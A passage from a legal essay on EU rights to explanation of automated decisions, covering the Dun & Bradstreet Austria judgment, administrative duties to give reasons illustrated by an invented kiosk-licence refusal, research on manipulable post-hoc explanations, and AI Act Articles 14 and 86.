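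Malgieri and Comandé (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*. They read the articles together as requiring transparent and comprehensible information, so that people can understand for themselves how a system uses their data. Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), doubted whether a right to explanation was the correct remedy, because individuals seldom have the time or expertise to use explanations. They expected more from duties on those who build systems, such as impact assessments and certification.

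Finck held in 2019 that the Court of Justice would have to settle the matter. Both sides had respectable arguments, and the text of the GDPR could support either.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court did so in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, the agency disclosed little. It said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which could not explain the refusal.

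An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling. CK went to court again, and the Vienna judges appointed an expert to specify what information the agency had to give her. This included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check these, the agency would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

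In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result of an automated decision. Its main argument was that people request this information to express their point of view and contest the decision under Article 22(3), which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. The Court cited Recital 71 in support but based the right on a binding article, which addresses Wachter and her co-authors' objection that a recital cannot create such a right.

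The expert's list went beyond what the Court required in some respects and fell short in others. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. However complex the system is, the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and "how they have been used", in the words of the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). For credit profiles, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018), but whether they work for complicated models is disputed.

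The judgment largely confirms what Selbst and Powles, and Malgieri and Comandé, argued the GDPR requires. It also means that publishing a smart contract's code is not enough. The insurer should tell the traveller, for example, that the data feed recorded a delay of 170 minutes, that the policy pays from 180, and that she would have received 150 euros if the delay had been ten minutes longer. She can then see that the recorded delay is wrong and what evidence she needs.

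Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that trade secrets protected its method. The Court held that a controller who believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria's data protection law generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR precludes such a provision because the interests must be weighed case by case.

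An insurer whose code is public will struggle to claim that its payout rule is a secret, but if it also relies on a fraud score from another firm, that firm may have a secret to protect. The traveller would then depend on an authority or court to examine the scoring for her. CK's case, which began with a phone contract for 10 euros a month, supports Edwards and Veale's doubts about relying on individuals to enforce such rights. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the Court's judgment, which sent the case back to Vienna.

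## Giving reasons when public authorities use automated systems

Someone who needs a licence usually has only one authority to ask, whereas a person refused a loan can try another bank. Administrative law therefore places duties on public authorities that private firms do not have. In her handbook chapter, Finck argued that whether machine learning harms principles such as transparency depends on how authorities use it, and she offered guiding principles for using it sustainably.

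Of the benefits Finck saw in machine learning, the detection of hidden correlations is the hardest to reconcile with giving reasons. A faster system can still apply the same rule, and an official can quote that rule to the applicant. But if a model finds that people who apply late on Sunday nights break their licence conditions more often, the authority can predict breaches better, yet a licensing law would not recognise the correlation as a ground for refusal.

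### What the reasons are for

In *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, Fink and Finck started from the fact that lawyers developed the controls on public power, including the duty to give reasons, with human decision-makers in mind. In *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Access to Justice*, Melanie Fink (2021) set out the standard for reasons from the Court of Justice's *Elf Aquitaine* judgment. The reasons must be clear enough for a court to review whether the decision was legal. They must also give the person affected enough information to judge whether the decision may contain an error, and to challenge it.

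AI can defeat both purposes, because officials cannot give reasons they do not have. *Article 41* (Fink and Gentile, 2023) gives the example of a traveller refused entry to the EU because a system classed him as a security risk. If the officer cannot tell which factors led to that classification, she can only explain the refusal by saying "because the AI system said so", which does not satisfy Article 41 of the Charter. Automation bias can lead to the same inadequate explanation even when the system is easy to understand, if the officer looks only at its result.

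Article 41 binds only the EU's own bodies. National authorities have an equivalent duty under the general principles of EU law when they act within the scope of EU law. Otherwise they follow national law, which commonly requires reasons too.

Fink and Finck thought the duty to give reasons left several points unclear when AI informs a decision. Melanie Fink had written in 2021 that it was unclear how detailed the reasons must be and what this requires of the system's design. She wanted the legislator to settle both points so that individuals would not have to litigate them.

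The laws that Fink and Finck examined next did not settle these questions either. Article 24 of the EUDPR restricts only solely automated decisions, so it does not apply when an official takes advice from a model but really makes the decision herself. It also protects only people whose personal data are involved, so it does not help a company seeking approval for a chemical. The draft AI Act did cover systems that merely assist. But as Melanie Fink pointed out, its Article 13 required high-risk systems to be transparent to their *user*, meaning the authority, and did not oblige the authority to explain anything to the person affected.

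Later judgments have narrowed the gap in data protection law. *SCHUFA* extended the rule on automated decisions to scores that a third party draws on strongly, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* confirmed the right to an explanation. Those cases concerned the GDPR, but under the EUDPR's preamble, matching provisions in the two regulations should be interpreted alike.

### A kiosk licence refused on a risk score

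Zußner and Wang (2026), in *The Unjustified Denial of a Licence*, worked with lawyers from other legal systems on an invented case in which a Ms Tramp asks her local authority for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program gives a negative opinion, and the official relies on it heavily. The authority refuses the licence, saying only that it "would be contrary to the public interest", and will not let her see the program.

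Leonardo Parona, who assessed the case under EU law, had little doubt that these reasons were inadequate. The Court of Justice does not expect authorities to set out every detail, but merely referring to an unintelligible opinion does not meet even that standard. The authority probably could not fix the decision by giving reasons in court, because Ms Tramp needs them when she decides whether to sue. Matthias Zußner also found the refusal unlawful under Austrian law. He thought she needed to understand the factors that led to it, but did not need the source code.

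Suppose the program's opinion was a risk score of 0.81, and the authority treats anyone above 0.70 as likely to break the conditions of a licence. "Your score was 0.81 and the limit is 0.70" would be true and almost useless. Ms Tramp could not tell whether the number rests on a mistake, and the licensing law presumably does not mention scores. A usable statement might give her the following (all details are invented):

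- The law allows the authority to refuse a licence to anyone who owes more than 1,000 euros in market fees.
- City records show that she owes 2,400 euros for a market stall she ran in 2024.
- She sent a receipt for 900 euros. The official accepted it, which leaves 1,500 euros.
- The program's score, calculated from payment records and years in business, prompted the official to check the fees. The official did not count it as evidence against her.
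- She can reapply once the debt is 1,000 euros or less, and can appeal to the administrative court within a month.

She could now contest the reasons by arguing, for example, that the stall belonged to her sister or that the city recorded a payment under the wrong name. The third item is included because people have a right to be heard before an EU body takes a measure against them, and Fink and Gentile note that the reasons must reflect what those people said.

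A simple way to check such a statement is to remove the score and see whether the remaining reasons still justify the refusal. Here they do, because the debt is enough. If they did not, the authority would have to justify the score by explaining which of the applicant's data produced it and why those data are relevant to the legal conditions for a licence.

The check can fail, because an official who has already seen 0.81 may look for a debt and overlook ten years of punctual payments. Melanie Fink suggested that authorities could have to explain how they considered other information and alternative outcomes, which would make such one-sidedness easier to spot. These explanations would also matter in court. Where EU bodies have wide discretion, judges look only for manifest errors, and damages require a sufficiently serious breach. The Court of Justice has treated reasonable reliance on another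 authority's assessment as a possible reason to exclude liability. Melanie Fink warned that people would find it much harder to win damages if the Court took the same view of reliance on a model.

### More than a hundred explanations

An authority that cannot justify its score may turn to software that produces post-hoc explanations. Bordt and colleagues objected to using such methods between opposing parties, because the provider is free to choose an explanation that the recipient cannot contest. They did not object to a developer using them to debug her own model, since she wants the most informative explanation.

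They tested this on public datasets. In one experiment, a model used 12 facts about people in the 1994 US census to predict who earned more than 50,000 dollars, and it was right 87% of the time. They then used four explanation methods to estimate how much each fact had contributed to the same prediction about the same person. SHAP, which compares a person with a reference population, gave age a large role. DiCE, which searches for changes that would reverse the prediction, ranked capital gains highest.

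On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues also found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations, the kind that DiCE produces, to choose from for each individual. They then trained a second type of model that was about as accurate as the first (74% against 76%). For a typical person about whom both models agreed, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the first model also worked for the second. A lender could therefore change the available explanations by changing the model, without changing that person's result.

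SHAP's explanation also depends on the comparison group. In an artificial example with two population groups, it attributed a result almost entirely to one feature when it compared the person with her own group, and to the other feature when it compared her with everybody. The authority in Ms Tramp's case would have to decide whether to compare her with other kiosk applicants or with all the city's traders, and no rule determines which is right.

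Bordt and colleagues trained two models on a breast cancer dataset, one with the actual diagnoses and one with randomly assigned diagnoses. The first classified 96% of cases correctly and the second 36%, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. A plausible-looking explanation is therefore no evidence that the model has learned anything.

These experiments show that explanations can be manipulated, but do not measure how often this happens. They also undermine some explanations more than others. When two methods disagree about whether age or capital gains mattered more, no fact settles which is right. Each of the 100 counterfactuals, by contrast, is true of the model, but an authority could mislead by choosing which ones to give. It could tell Ms Tramp that ten more years in business would have got her the licence, and leave out that paying off 500 euros would have done the same.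 This is a problem for the suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that counterfactuals could be enough, because the Court did not say who chooses them.

A public authority has no profit to protect and a duty to apply the law correctly, but it becomes the applicant's adversary once she appeals. It then has to defend its decision against her, and a vague or flattering explanation of that decision helps its case.

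Bordt and colleagues preferred to examine the model directly. An outside examiner who wants to check whether the explanations match the model must be able to submit cases to it and see the results, and with that access she no longer needs the explanations. For example, she could submit pairs of licence applications that differ only in nationality and count how often the results differ. Access to the source code and training data would allow more thorough tests, though these take staff and money, and none would identify the one correct explanation. If the law is to leave the operator no discretion, the only solution they saw was to forbid black-box models and use ones that people can read. They were cautious about this too, because they knew of no research on how well readable models work when the parties have opposing interests.

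Audits of this kind are the better way to find discrimination. But Ms Tramp cannot learn from them why the authority refused *her*, so they cannot replace a statement of reasons. The readable model is the more useful proposal for giving reasons. If the score simply added up points for six known factors, the official could list the points and Ms Tramp could check them.

### Is the human standard enough?

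Some legal scholars think it is misguided to look inside the model for an explanation. They start from Danish law, compare it with that of several other European jurisdictions, and argue that authorities should explain automated decisions by the same standard as human ones. Their example is a parent who stays at home with a sick child and claims compensation for lost earnings. If the authority refuses because the illness is not "serious", it must cite the statute, state the relevant facts and explain why this illness does not qualify. Nobody expects it to describe what happened in the caseworker's brain, and they consider a model's mathematical weights equally irrelevant. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, similarly distinguish between transparency of the system and of the rationale, and argue that people need the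 rationale to contest a decision.

This is largely right about what the letter should contain. The statement that Ms Tramp can use contains no weights. The approach also leaves the authority fully responsible for its decision, however that decision was made.

The comparison with the brain is less helpful for judging whether the stated reasons are the real ones. Human officials also rationalise, but one can question a caseworker, and she will usually feel bound by her reasons in the next case. Nothing similar ties a model's score to the letter that accompanies it. The model may have given Ms Tramp a lower score because of her postcode, while the letter cites a debt that the authority ignores in other applicants. Danish law requires reasons to be truthful as well as sufficient.

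The same scholars propose an "administrative Turing test", in which an authority may use algorithmic decisions only if a person cannot immediately tell them from human ones. This test would detect clumsy or incomplete reasoning but miss false reasoning that is well written, which has become the more pressing problem because generative AI can write fluent reasons for almost any result. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) raises the question of whether it is legal and moral to make justification so easy for decision-makers, under the heading "Thinking as a Non-Delegable Duty". An official who reads the generated reasons only after an automated score has decided the matter has delegated her thinking to the system.

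In *Evolving AI-based Automation* (2023), Galetta and Hofmann defended automation on stricter conditions. They argued that AI systems can comply with the rule of law if a legal basis defines in some detail what the system may do, and if each decision comes with detailed reasons, especially about the information and data behind it. They considered such reasons a precondition for any human review. They also warned that a procedure can look semi-automated because an official is involved, even though its outcome depends largely on the machine, so one has to examine what the decision is actually based on.

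Galetta and Hofmann's conditions would improve Ms Tramp's position considerably. A licensing law could state that the program may consult fee records but not postcodes, and that its score may trigger a check but never justify a refusal. She and the court could then verify both points. But a law cannot state in advance the rule a model will learn from data. They acknowledged that algorithms calculate from past correlations and need not contain any normative justification. Even if Ms Tramp knows that the program used her fee records and her years in business, she does not know how it combined them into 0.81. These conditions therefore work best when the law also prevents the score from deciding the case, or requires a model simple enough to read.

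### Articles 14 and 86 of the AI Act

The adopted AI Act goes further than the draft that Fink and Finck criticised. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it, and must be aware of automation bias. Melanie Fink welcomed the draft's recognition of this bias but doubted that it was sufficient. The adopted article still deals with the official's ability to oversee the system, and gives the applicant no right to learn whether the official did so.

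Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which was not in the draft, lets a person affected by a decision demand an explanation from the deployer, here the authority. The authority must give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated, so the right fills the gap that the EUDPR left where officials take advice from a model.

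However, the right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as employment, education, public benefits and migration, and excludes those for critical infrastructure. Kiosk licences are not on the list, so Parona doubted that Ms Tramp could use Article 86. She probably could have used it if she had applied for housing benefit.

Article 86 also applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide such a right. AlgoSoc takes this to give precedence to the GDPR's right to an explanation, while *Déjà vu?*, an article comparing the two laws, finds that Article 86 gives complementary protection. The two views are compatible because Article 86, unlike the GDPR's right, does not depend on a solely automated decision. The duty to give reasons should not displace Article 86 either, because that duty does not expressly require an authority to describe the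 role of an AI system.

Simona Demková, in MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation*, criticised Article 86 for placing the duty on the deployer alone. Her example is ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who do not need a visa. An officer might explain a refusal by saying that she searched the system, got a hit and checked it manually. Demková thought this would probably satisfy Article 86, although the traveller would be no better informed and the officer could not know whether the profiling behind the hit was discriminatory. She proposed reading Article 86 together with the duty to give reasons, so that the officer would have to ask the system's provider for the missing information. This is a sensible reading, but Article 86 does not mention the provider, and a court would have to read that obligation into it. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right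 to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), asked for official guidelines. It wants deployers to explain, without waiting for a request, which specific data were used and how they led to the outcome.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, including Article 14, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

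Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, appears not to have been postponed. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, obligations that the amendments do not specifically address keep their old dates, which would mean that the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part, so an authority could argue that until December 2027 there are no high-risk systems to which the right could apply. The better answer is that Article 86 refers to a list that already exists, though the point is open to argument.

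Neither date affects Ms Tramp's case, because the program used in it is not on the list. If the official drew strongly on the score of 0.81, Ms Tramp can argue from *SCHUFA* that the score was itself a solely automated decision, and ask for an explanation under the GDPR. If the official gave the score only some weight and then made her own decision, that argument fails, and Ms Tramp has to rely on the ordinary duty to give reasons.
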